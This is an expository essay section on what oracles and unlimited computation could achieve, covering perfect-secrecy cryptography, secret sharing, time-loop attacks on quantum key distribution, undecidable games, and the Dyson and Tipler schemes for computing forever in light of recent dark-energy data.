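In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined a cipher as having perfect secrecy if intercepting the encrypted text doesn't change the odds of what the message was. The one-time pad achieves this. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random letters at least as long as the message, and use each letter once. To encrypt the message, the sender numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25, adds a key letter to each message letter, and subtracts 26 if the sum is 26 or more.

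| | Letters | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Message | WAIT | 22, 0, 8, 19 |
| Key | KRPD | 10, 17, 15, 3 |
| Encrypted text | GRXW | 6, 17, 23, 22 |
| A different key | BJGS | 1, 9, 6, 18 |
| Message that key would give | FIRE | 5, 8, 17, 4 |

An eavesdropper who intercepts GRXW can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. Together they produce every four-letter text exactly once, including WAIT and FIRE. Since all keys were equally likely, each message had the same chance of becoming GRXW. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that WAIT was 70% likely and FIRE 30%, those are still the right odds. An oracle's owner could list every candidate but would have no better basis than those odds for choosing between them.

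Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Stinson's *Cryptography* gives a short proof. For any encrypted text an eavesdropper might intercept, every possible message must have a key that turns it into that text, because otherwise the interception would rule that message out. No key can turn two different messages into the same text, because the receiver could not tell which one the sender meant. Each message therefore needs its own key, and a pad for a gigabyte of unrestricted data must be a gigabyte long.

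The key must also be truly random. If a program stretches a 256-bit seed into a long pad, the attacker can search for the seed. If the same pad encrypts two English texts, the attacker can subtract one encrypted text from the other to cancel the key. The remaining difference between the original texts is usually enough to recover both.

Storing one-time pads would be easy for a technologically mature civilization. At one bit per thousand atoms, a kilogram of carbon could hold 5 × 10²² random bits, enough to encrypt a trillion bits per second for about 1,600 years. Delivering the pads is harder, because someone has to carry each one to the other end in advance, and a thief who copies it on the way can read every message encrypted with it. Even without the pad, an eavesdropper can see when messages pass and how long they are, unless the users send encrypted filler at a constant rate.

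### Forged messages and stolen keys

Perfect secrecy does not prevent tampering. An attacker who guesses that GRXW means WAIT can change it to PZGH, which the receiver will decrypt as FIRE.

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed how to detect forgeries, whatever the forger can compute, in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). A simple version works like this:

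1. The users choose a prime number p, which can be public, and share two secret random numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1.
2. To send a number m below p, the sender attaches a tag, which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p.
3. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match.

Suppose p is 7, a is 3 and b is 5. The message 2 gets the tag 4, because 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. An attacker who sees this message and tag can narrow the secret down to seven equally likely pairs of a and b. But those pairs give seven different tags for the message 6, so a forger has a 1 in 7 chance of guessing the right one.

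If p is the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the chance that one attempt succeeds is below 1 in 10³⁸. An attacker who made a billion attempts per second for a billion years would have about one chance in five trillion of succeeding.

Authentication needs much less key than secrecy. The users can split a long message into blocks m₁, m₂, …, m_L and use m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_La^L + b as the tag. If messages have a fixed length, a forger's chance of success is at most L/p. For a million blocks, or about 16 megabytes, that chance is below 1 in 10³², and the key is still only 254 bits. For later messages, the users can keep a and replace only b.

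Adi Shamir's 1979 method of secret sharing protects a stored key from thieves. Suppose any two of three officials should be able to recover a secret number, but one alone should learn nothing about it. To share the secret 7, someone picks a random slope, such as 3, calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, and divides each result by 11. The remainders are 10, 2 and 5, and each official gets one.

Any two values determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. The official who holds 10 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so an oracle would not help that official. To require k officials, the method uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients, and any k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

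### Commitments

If two people can both compute without limit, there are some tasks they cannot do just by exchanging messages. One is *commitment*, which is like sealing a prediction in an envelope. Alice chooses 0 or 1. Bob must not be able to find out which until she reveals it, and she must not be able to change it.

When Alice commits to one of two values by exchanging messages with Bob, one of them can always cheat by searching through the private choices Alice could have made. If only one value fits those messages, Bob can find out which before Alice reveals it. If both values fit, Alice can find private choices that go with the other value and claim that she made those.

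If only one of Alice and Bob has an oracle, and both know which one, Alice can still commit to a value. If Bob has the oracle, they can use a scheme that hides the value perfectly and relies on Alice's limited computing power to stop her from changing it. If Alice has it, they can use a scheme that makes the value impossible to change and relies on Bob's limited computing power to keep it hidden. Either scheme would fail if the other person secretly had an oracle too, or found a fast way to break it with an ordinary computer. They could avoid this problem by leaving the value in a sealed envelope with someone they both trust.

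### Quantum keys and time loops

Quantum key distribution can create new pads without a courier. In Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard's 1984 method, Alice sends Bob single photons, each polarized vertically, horizontally or along one of two diagonals. For each photon, Bob randomly chooses between a measurement that distinguishes vertical from horizontal and one that distinguishes the two diagonals. He and Alice then openly compare whether each of them used the straight or the diagonal pair for each photon, but not the bits themselves, and keep the bits for which their pairs match.

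An eavesdropper who measures the photons in transit must guess which measurement to make. She guesses wrong half the time, which disturbs the photon and makes Bob's result random. About a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep will then disagree. If they compare 100 of these bits and find no errors, the chance that she measured every photon this way is about one in three trillion. They also need a short secret key from the start to authenticate their discussion, or she could impersonate each of them to the other.

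This security relies on physics instead of limits on computing. In quantum mechanics, no measurement can distinguish all four polarizations with certainty. Brun, Harrington and Wilde proved in *Localized closed timelike curves can perfectly distinguish quantum states* (2008) that a time loop would make such a measurement possible if the loop follows David Deutsch's rule that whatever goes round it must come back unchanged.

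The simplest case is distinguishing a particle in state 0 from one in state S, a superposition for which an ordinary measurement would give 0 half the time.

1. The eavesdropper takes a particle that has just come out of the time loop and keeps it, and sends the intercepted particle towards the loop in its place.
2. If the kept particle is a 1, she applies an operation to the intercepted particle that would turn S into 1. The intercepted particle then enters the loop.
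3. She measures the kept particle.

If the intercepted particle is in state 0, only a 0 can consistently go round the loop, so she measures 0. If it is in state S, only a 1 can, so she measures 1. In that case the particle she keeps is a 1, so the operation turns S into 1, which enters the loop and comes out as the particle she kept. She therefore learns the state with certainty.

With two particles in the loop, a similar procedure distinguishes all four of Alice's polarizations. The eavesdropper can identify each photon and send Bob an identical one, so Alice and Bob find no errors. Brun and colleagues proved that this attack works against every method of key distribution in which one person prepares particles and the other measures them.

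The physics that provides an oracle might therefore break quantum key distribution, even though the oracle alone would not. As described earlier, a computer with a time loop and unlimited storage would be as powerful as one with a halting oracle. A civilization that got its oracle this way could probably also use the time loop to break quantum key distribution. This attack would not be possible with an oracle based on a Malament–Hogarth spacetime that has no time loops. Pads delivered by courier would be safe from the attack in either case, because they don't depend on quantum states being hard to identify.

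Brun and colleagues also see their result as a possible reason to doubt that time loops exist, or that Deutsch's rule describes them correctly. If time loops existed and followed that rule, a single two-state particle could carry any number of readable bits, whereas ordinary quantum mechanics allows only one.

### Random play against a perfect predictor

In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent computes. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this guarantee to every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a strategy, possibly random, that secures at least a fixed average payoff against any opponent.

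For example, suppose a defender can guard one of two depots each night. One holds goods worth 3 and the other goods worth 1, and an attacker who chooses the unguarded depot takes what it holds. The defender should guard the large depot with probability 3/4. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average from either the large depot (3 × 1/4) or the small one (1 × 3/4), so an oracle could not help the attacker do better.

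The defender's choices have to be truly random. If a program with a 256-bit seed chooses the depot, each night's choice reveals about 0.81 bits, so an oracle could usually identify the seed after a little over 300 nights. The attacker could then choose the unguarded depot every night and gain 1.5 on average, twice as much as before. A radioactive sample, though useless as a computer, would be a good source of random choices. The defender should also make each choice as late as possible, so that spies have little time to report it.

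Minimax guarantees a player the best result they can secure against every opponent, though that result may not be good. The player also has to find the strategy. This takes one line of algebra for two depots, but for Go it is far beyond any ordinary computer. An oracle's owner could find a best move in Go with a few queries. Much of an oracle's advantage would come from large finite games like Go.

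### Games that only an oracle can play perfectly

Given enough time, an ordinary computer could play any finite game as well as a player with an oracle. In 1957 Michael Rabin published a game that an ordinary computer cannot play as well, however long it runs. Suppes (1958) explains the rules in a review. Both players know a computable function g. The first player picks a whole number i, the second sees i and picks j, and the first sees j and picks k. The first player wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise the second player wins.

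Let G be the set of values that g takes. Rabin chose g so that infinitely many numbers are outside G, but no program can list infinitely many of them without including a member of G. The second player can always win by picking j so that i + j is outside G. If a program could find such a j for every i, running it for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on would give an infinite list of numbers outside G, which is impossible.

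With a halting oracle, the second player can win every time. For j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the player asks the oracle whether a search for a k with g(k) = i + j ever halts, and picks the first j for which the search doesn't halt. Rabin proved that if the second player always uses the same ordinary program instead, the first player can discover a winning strategy after finitely many games.

The advantage might be smaller in practice. In Emil Post's original example of such a set, at least half the numbers up to any large limit are outside G. A second player could therefore pick j at random from a huge range and win about half the time or more. The first player must also name k, which might have too many digits to write down.

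Winning some games requires far more than a halting oracle. Blass (1972) proved that every game with computable rules has a winning strategy at one of the coded stages of the Turing jump described earlier, but that the stage needed can be arbitrarily high.

Some questions about even a commercial card game are undecidable. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a Turing machine inside a legal two-player game of Magic: The Gathering. Creatures represent the machine's tape. Each creature's type, such as Elf or Sliver, encodes one of 18 symbols, and its strength encodes its distance from the machine's head.

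At each step, the cards in play force a player called Alice to cast a spell that kills the creature at the head. The death triggers another card, which creates a creature of the type the machine's rules specify. Further forced spells change the creatures' strengths, which moves the head. Alice wins if the machine halts, and the game is a draw if it runs forever.

Neither player has any choices left in this position, so knowing the outcome doesn't help them. But a player deciding whether to enter such a position would benefit from asking a halting oracle who would win. Churchill and colleagues give a tournament-legal 60-card deck that, with the right draw, could set up the machine on the first turn. Players are unlikely to set it up in ordinary matches, so an oracle would rarely help in this way.

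In *Magic*, Biderman (2020) added a stage before the machine starts, in which the players take turns picking the numbers that become its input. Suppose Bob picks n, then Alice picks p, and the machine halts only if p is greater than n and both p and p + 2 are prime. Alice has a winning strategy if and only if the twin prime conjecture is true. More turns allow more alternations of "for all" and "there exists". Biderman concludes that no oracle at a finite level can determine, for every position, whether a player has a winning strategy.

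### Opponents that only an oracle can answer

An oracle can also help against an opponent that is an ordinary program. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that when players give later rounds less weight, many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have computable strategies to which no program can play a best reply.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) studies players who care only about their long-run average payoff. Its method gives the following strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

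1. The strategy normally cooperates, but rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on test the other player. Round 2ᵗ is about program number t, run with its own number as input.
2. In that round, the other player must cooperate if the program outputs 0 and defect if it outputs anything else. If the program never halts, either move is acceptable.
3. The strategy gradually runs all the programs to check past answers. If it finds a wrong answer, or if the other player defects outside a test, it defects forever.

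A player with a halting oracle can pass every test and average 3 points, but no ordinary program can. For any program R that plays this game, there is another program P that computes R's move in the test about P, then outputs 1 if R cooperates and 0 if R defects. R's move in that test is therefore wrong, and once the strategy detects the error, R can average at most 1 point.

The discovery could take far too long to matter. The test about program t doesn't come until round 2ᵗ, and the strategy can't detect a wrong answer until the program halts, which may take a Busy Beaver number of steps. A player who cared only about an ordinary span of time would often lose little by guessing.

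Dargaj and Simonsen proved that strategies like this exist exactly when some move by the opponent prevents a player from getting their highest possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, every move has a winning reply, so an ordinary program can beat any computable strategy by working out its next move.

They also describe strategies with no best reply. Against one of these, a player does better the longer they wait before making a particular move, but does badly if they never make it. No oracle can find the best time to move, because waiting one more round is always better.

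### When computing more is a handicap

Sometimes a player does worse because it can compute more. In Gary Drescher's *agent simulates predictor* problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

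The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the closed box contains the million. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might treat the prediction as depending on its own choice, take only the closed box, and get the million.

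A weak civilization could exploit a strong one in a similar way. Suppose both claim the same star, and both would lose more from a war than the star is worth. The weak side installs a simple program that nobody can change and that will fight if the other side takes the star. The oracle's owner verifies that the program will do this and backs down. If the owner could not verify this, the threat might not have worked.

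In both cases, the problem comes from what others know about the strong agent. The agent might avoid this problem by adopting a policy before it runs any simulation, such as always taking one box or never yielding to threats, provided others could recognize the policy. It could also keep its power secret.

### Sole possession, concealment and parity

We can only infer how an oracle would change the balance between rival civilizations if only one of them had it. The owner could start by reading its archive of intercepted messages. It could also search any software it had a copy of for an input that would let it take control of that software.

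The owner could also encrypt its messages without using couriers to deliver keys. Two of its offices, each with an oracle, could calculate the same digits of Chaitin's Omega and use them as a one-time pad. Ordinary programs can't reliably predict these digits, so a rival without an oracle could not read the messages. But if the rival recorded the messages and later acquired an oracle, it could calculate the same digits and decrypt them.

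The rival could still defend itself by using one-time pads, making random choices, and disconnecting its most important computers from outside networks. The owner's advantage in code-breaking would therefore shrink as the rival adapted. The owner's advantage in finding proofs and designs would last longer and would probably matter more.

The owner would have a reason to hide the oracle, because a rival that did not know about it would not adapt. But using the information could expose its source. During the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent reconnaissance planes to find ships that they had already located by decoding messages, so that the enemy would blame the planes. An oracle's owner would need similar cover stories. If each use had a 1% chance of revealing the oracle, the secret would last 100 uses on average. A use would then be worthwhile only if it gained the owner more than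 about 1% of the value of continued secrecy.

A cautious rival might adapt without waiting for proof that an oracle exists. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to encryption that resists quantum computers, although the findings posed no practical threat. A credible rumor of an oracle could similarly lead a civilization to pay for couriers and one-time pads, even if no oracle existed.

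Public-key encryption would still not be safe if both sides had halting oracles. A defender might try a cipher that consults the oracle, since the oracle is not guaranteed to answer questions about programs that use it. But for messages of limited length, the cipher's queries would all fit within some number of bits, n. An attacker could use about n queries to count how many programs of at most n bits halt. As described earlier, an ordinary program that contains this count can work out the oracle's answers to all the cipher's queries, however slowly. The attacker could then replace the queries with that program and search for the message as before.

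Omega's digits would also stop working as a one-time pad, so both sides would need to share keys by courier or, if physics allowed it, by quantum key distribution. As with the equally powerful players discussed earlier, neither side could be sure of predicting how the other would use its oracle. If one side built a second-level oracle, it could predict the other's oracle-assisted plans, given a full description of them. The other side would have no general way to predict the first side's plans.

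## Unlimited computation over infinite time: Dyson and Tipler

A civilization without an oracle might still hope to compute forever. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler each proposed a way to do this. Dyson's requires a universe that expands and cools without end, while Tipler's requires one that collapses.

### Why cold computers use less energy

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of memory releases a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this takes heat of at least

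E = kT ln 2.

Erasing a bit at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that now fills space, the minimum is about 110 times lower. A civilization with a fixed store of energy can therefore erase more bits if it waits for the universe to cool.

Steps that lose no information have no such minimum. A computer that could run every step backward might use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough. But once its memory is full, it has to erase something before it can record anything new.

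### Dyson's scheme

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so life could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed a scaling law. If a copy of a creature had all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, it would have the same experiences, slowed by that factor.

A person at 300 kelvin has about one moment of consciousness per second, so a copy at 3 kelvin would take 100 seconds over each one. Each moment would also use a hundredth of the energy. Power therefore falls with the square of the temperature θ:

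power = kfQθ²

Here Q is the number of bits of entropy a creature produces per moment, and f is a constant chosen so that one moment lasts one second at 300 kelvin. Dyson estimated that a person uses 200 watts, which makes Q about 10²³. The copy at 3 kelvin would need 0.02 watts.

Slowing down is not enough, because of waste heat. Dyson proved that as a body cools, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces. Below some temperature, the body would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. For a society as complex as humankind, with as many electrons as Earth's biosphere, this minimum temperature is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. Because the society could not cool further, its power use could not fall below a fixed minimum, and it would eventually exhaust any finite store of energy.

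Dyson's remedy was hibernation. The society thinks for a fraction g of the time and sleeps for the rest, while its radiators keep working. He let both g and θ fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe in multiples of its present age. The totals from now on are then proportional to:

- Subjective time: ∫ gθ dt = ∫ t^(−3/4) dt = 4t^(1/4) − 4, which grows without limit.
- Energy: ∫ gθ² dt = ∫ t^(−9/8) dt = 8 − 8t^(−1/8), which never exceeds 8.

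The society would have infinitely many moments of thought but would use only as much energy in total as it would at today's rate over eight times the universe's present age. Any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 in place of 3/8 also allows infinitely many moments on a finite amount of energy. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, the society would live at about 9.5 kelvin, be awake 3% of the time, and average one moment of thought every 1,000 seconds. It would have used 68% of its energy, and the remaining 32% would last forever.

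Dyson estimated the total energy at 6 × 10³⁰ joules for a society as complex as humankind. He compared this with eight hours of the Sun's output, but at the Sun's measured power it is a little over four hours' worth.

Endless thought also needs endless memory, or the society would have to forget its past to make room for new experience. Dyson accepted that a finite number of atoms can hold only a finite digital memory. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities instead, such as the angle between two stars, which later observers could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow with the logarithm of time. If it held m bits at time t, it would hold 2m bits at time t².

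### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Two decades later, the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilization can think forever in any expanding universe.

Krauss and Starkman showed that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. Gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region before the expansion carries the rest away, and background radiation thins out so fast that a collector catches only finitely many photons even in infinite time. Dyson's scheme needs only finite energy, so this limit alone does not rule it out. But the same limit leaves the civilization with finitely many particles and a finite amount of information. They concluded that even a computer that used no energy could carry out only finitely many different computations.

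Hibernation also requires an alarm clock. A clock made of finitely many particles eventually breaks down through heat or quantum fluctuations, and if no working clock is left while everyone is asleep, nobody wakes to repair one. Spare clocks would postpone this, perhaps enormously, but their number is also finite.

The third objection depends on what drives the expansion. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, which they attribute to *dark energy*, an energy of empty space. If its density stays constant, space will always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin with Krauss and Starkman's figures. Refrigeration below that temperature would use more energy than it saved.

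Dyson's schedule would reach that temperature after roughly 10⁹⁶ years and a few times 10³⁹ moments of thought. The remaining energy would power at most about twice as many again, so the total would be finite. Krauss and Starkman described their limits as perhaps of more philosophical than practical interest.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides could be right. A digital computer of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Once the temperature falls far below that gap, the computer freezes, so digital life must end. Dyson instead proposed a cloud of dust grains that process information through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. If the cloud became 100 times wider, each grain would have 1,000 times as many states,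 or about ten more bits.

This answers the argument from finite memory, if such a cloud can really think, but it does not remove the minimum temperature. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing Dyson's later writing, says that his scheme fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

Dyson also mentioned a theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, in which a wave focuses on a point where its strength is a number no digital computer can calculate. He noted that the theorem does not prove that analog life would survive. It also does not make the dust cloud a hypercomputer, because using such a number would require infinitely precise measurement.

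### Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson had also considered a universe that ends in a collapse and found it hopeless. The background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left before the end. A society that kept pace with this rise would have finite subjective time, because ∫ τ^(−2/3) dτ converges as τ → 0, but it would need infinite energy, because ∫ τ^(−4/3) dτ diverges. If it sped up further, it could think more but would still need infinite energy.

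Tipler proposed a source for that energy. In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), he argued that a true universal Turing machine must be able to process and store infinitely many bits before the universe ends. He concluded that this is possible only if the universe is closed (finite in space) and collapses to a single point, which he called the Omega Point. "Single point" here means that every place can keep exchanging signals with every other until the end.

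The scheme works as follows:

1. The universe shrinks faster in some directions than in others. Radiation from different parts of the sky then has different temperatures, and an engine can run on the difference.
2. The energy available this way grows without limit as the collapse continues. *From 2100 to the End of Time*, Tipler's popular account, explains that it has to, because a shrinking region with constant energy could hold less and less information.
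3. Living things spread through the whole universe and steer the collapse, so that the direction of fastest shrinking keeps changing. Signals can then cross the universe in every direction, infinitely many times.
4. Computation speeds up like the accelerating machine described earlier, so infinitely many steps fit in before the end.

The inhabitants would have an endless series of new thoughts, as Dyson's society would, but they would have them all within a finite time as measured by a clock.

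The scheme raises the same doubt as the accelerating machine. Einstein's theory of gravity would have to hold at every scale down to zero, but most physicists expect it to fail near the Planck length. The computer would also have to survive temperatures that rise without limit. Even if physics allowed all this, the inhabitants of every region would have to cooperate in steering the collapse.

Tipler's scheme requires the universe to collapse, which an accelerating universe with constant dark energy never does. In a reply published in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler argued that particle physics would let future life control the acceleration. Nobody has demonstrated such control, so his reply adds another large assumption.

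### What the dark-energy results reopen

Since 2024, a survey of the positions of tens of millions of galaxies has raised doubts about whether dark energy is constant. The survey uses the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, on a telescope in Arizona. Researchers describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is always −1 if dark energy is constant. They compare this with a formula in which w changes steadily with the size of the universe:

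w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today.

The evidence that dark energy is changing is suggestive, but it has weakened. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), the 2025 analysis favored changing dark energy at 3.1σ when combined with the oldest light in the universe. Adding supernovae, exploding stars used as distance markers, gave 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the sample. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) added a more precise measurement of the expansion when the universe was about a third of its present size. The significance fell to 2.7σ without supernovae, and to 3.2σ with a recalibrated version of the sample that had given 4.2σ. If dark energy were constant, a 3.2σ result would arise by chance about once in 700 times. Taken alone, the new measurement agrees better with constant dark energy.

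*Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a catalog of almost 3,000 supernovae that also favors changing dark energy. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the DESI result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it. DESI has finished its five-year map, and researchers are now analyzing the full data.

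Even a firm detection would not settle the distant future, because the formula describes the past and the data don't require w to keep following it. If w did follow it, with the best-fit values w₀ = −0.82 and w_a = −0.65, w would rise above −1/3 once the universe had grown by about 75%, and dark energy would stop driving acceleration. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists three possible outcomes: dark energy could regain its strength, fade toward zero, or become negative enough to make the universe collapse.

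In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) calculated an example of the third. Their model gives empty space a constant negative energy and adds a very light particle whose positive energy currently outweighs it. In the version that best fits the data, the universe stops growing about 11 billion years from now, at 1.7 times its present size, and ends when it is 33 billion years old. They acknowledge that a wide range of other values also fits, including a constant energy of zero, which would let the universe expand forever.

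| Future of dark energy | Dyson's scheme | Tipler's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant or regains its strength | Fails, because of the acceleration | Fails, because there is no collapse |
| Fades to zero | No minimum temperature, but clocks still wear out and memory may still be finite | Fails, because there is no collapse |
| Becomes negative enough to cause a collapse | Fails, because time is finite | Has its collapse, but still needs a single end point, steering and unlimited energy |

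The results therefore make both schemes slightly more plausible than they seemed in 2000, though only one could work in any given future. The increase is larger for Dyson's scheme, because fading dark energy requires a smaller departure from current theory than a collapse does.

### Why endless computation is not an oracle

If one of the schemes worked and its memory grew forever, the civilization could answer limit-computable questions, those for which a program can revise its guess until it settles on the right answer. It still could not do what a halting oracle does.

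For example, a civilization in Dyson's universe could run Antihydra, one of the unclassified six-state machines, forever. If the machine never halts, as seems almost certain, the guess "never halts" would be right from the first day, but running the machine would never confirm this. If the civilization ran all the unclassified six-state machines, there would be some date after which every guess about them was right, but it could not recognize that date just by waiting.

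To settle on the right answer, the computer must also become more reliable over time. If it had the same small chance of an uncorrected error every year, it would make infinitely many errors, and its guesses might never settle. The expected number of errors over all time must be finite, which is a stricter version of the alarm-clock problem.

Slowly growing memory would be enough, because any program that halts needs only a finite amount of memory, and the civilization would eventually have that amount. If memory grew only logarithmically, as in Dyson's scenario, the answers would arrive enormously later.

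Endless time is much less useful with a fixed memory. Without new input, the computer must eventually stop or repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman called this "eternal reshuffling of the same data". Some guesses about whether a program halts would also stay wrong forever. If a program halts only after using more memory than the civilization has, the civilization cannot follow it to the end and may never revise its guess that the program never halts.

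A computer in Tipler's universe would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, but no one could read the result of the completed run. At every moment before the end, the computer has taken only finitely many steps. The run is complete only at the final singularity, which is a boundary of spacetime and not a moment within it. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, by contrast, an observer can reach a point with the computer's entire run in its past and then act on the answer.

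Tipler would dispute this. He regards the Omega Point as a person who knows infinitely much, according to a review of his book *The Physics of Immortality* in the London Review of Books. Even if the Omega Point, which is a boundary, could know something, it would have no later moment in which to use the knowledge. Like Dyson's society, the inhabitants of Tipler's universe would have guesses that might be right but that they could not confirm.

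How much this matters depends on whether a decision can be reversed. Suppose a civilization wants to keep a machine switched on only if its program will never do something forbidden. If the civilization can tolerate one violation, it can run the machine until the first one and then switch it off, so it makes at most one mistake. If the first violation would destroy the civilization, being right in the limit doesn't help, and the civilization would need a proof that the program is safe, or an oracle.

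## What a civilization could do if physics allows only ordinary computation

The statement that physics allows only ordinary computation could mean that a Turing machine with enough time and memory could simulate anything a civilization can build. It could also mean that a civilization can only ever perform finitely many operations on finitely many bits. If Dyson's scheme worked, his society would have no oracle but would never run out of operations, so it could eventually answer every decidable question. A civilization limited to finitely many operations would have to leave most decidable questions unanswered, as well as the undecidable ones.

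### How firm is the claim about computability?

No experiment can show that hypercomputers are impossible everywhere, so the claim that physics allows only ordinary computation depends on theory. In 2025 Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argued against it, saying that no algorithm could simulate the universe because any formal theory of physics leaves some truths unprovable. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can follow rules without proving anything about them. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. A few lines of code can calculate each step, even though no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Undecidable questions about physics are therefore not evidence that hypercomputers are possible.

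Physicists disagree about whether the computing power a theory allows can count against it. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* rejects semiclassical gravity, in which matter is quantum but gravity is not, because it would make computers too powerful. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the universe's computing power should be found by observation. The second view is safer here, since a civilization that wants to know whether hypercomputers exist can't start by assuming they don't.

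Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, instead look at how particular machines would fail. The simplest uses the twin paradox. A user leaves a computer at home, travels at nearly the speed of light, and returns to find that the computer has been running for much longer than the trip seemed to take. But the traveler has to accelerate, and quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat. If the traveler can survive temperatures up to T, and the trip takes a time τ by the traveler's own clock, the computer's time exceeds τ by a factor α that satisfies

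ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. This rules out an infinite speed-up but hardly restricts a finite one. At room temperature, it allows a factor of e^(10¹⁴) for each second of travel, and the fuel would run out long before that.

In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the computer could run forever and still signal its user within a finite time on the user's clock. Borsten and Kim find that in one example, anti-de Sitter space, the computer would sit in faint radiation of constant temperature. In any ordinary span of time, the computer is very unlikely to meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it, but over infinite time it almost surely will. The user would also be misled, because a destroyed computer sends no signal, and the user would take the lack of a signal to mean that the program never halts.

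In another version, the user falls into a rotating black hole and sees the computer's endless future on the way. Real black holes evaporate, though. Surrounding heat could prevent this, but it would eventually destroy the computer outside. The user would also probably burn up at the hole's inner horizon.

Borsten and Kim's argument makes relativistic hypercomputation much less plausible, but it doesn't prove it impossible. The argument relies partly on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, and it doesn't cover users who travel as pure information at the speed of light.

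### Where the figure of 10¹²⁰ operations comes from

The best-known limits on quantity are Seth Lloyd's. To flip a bit, a computer must change from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy E above its minimum needs at least a time πħ/2E to do this. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, concludes that a computer can perform at most

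2E/πħ operations per second.

One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives the limit mentioned earlier of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Running many processors in parallel doesn't raise the total, because N processors that share the energy each work N times more slowly. Storing b bits takes 2ᵇ distinguishable states, and the entropy of a kilogram of matter in one liter limits its memory to about 10³¹ bits. Ordinary laptops fall far short of both limits, because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their parts, where it isn't used for computing, and they use billions of electrons to store a bit.

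Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same reasoning to everything within reach of light since the Big Bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, the energy in that region is roughly ρc² × (ct)³. Multiplying by t and dividing by ħ gives

operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information as well.

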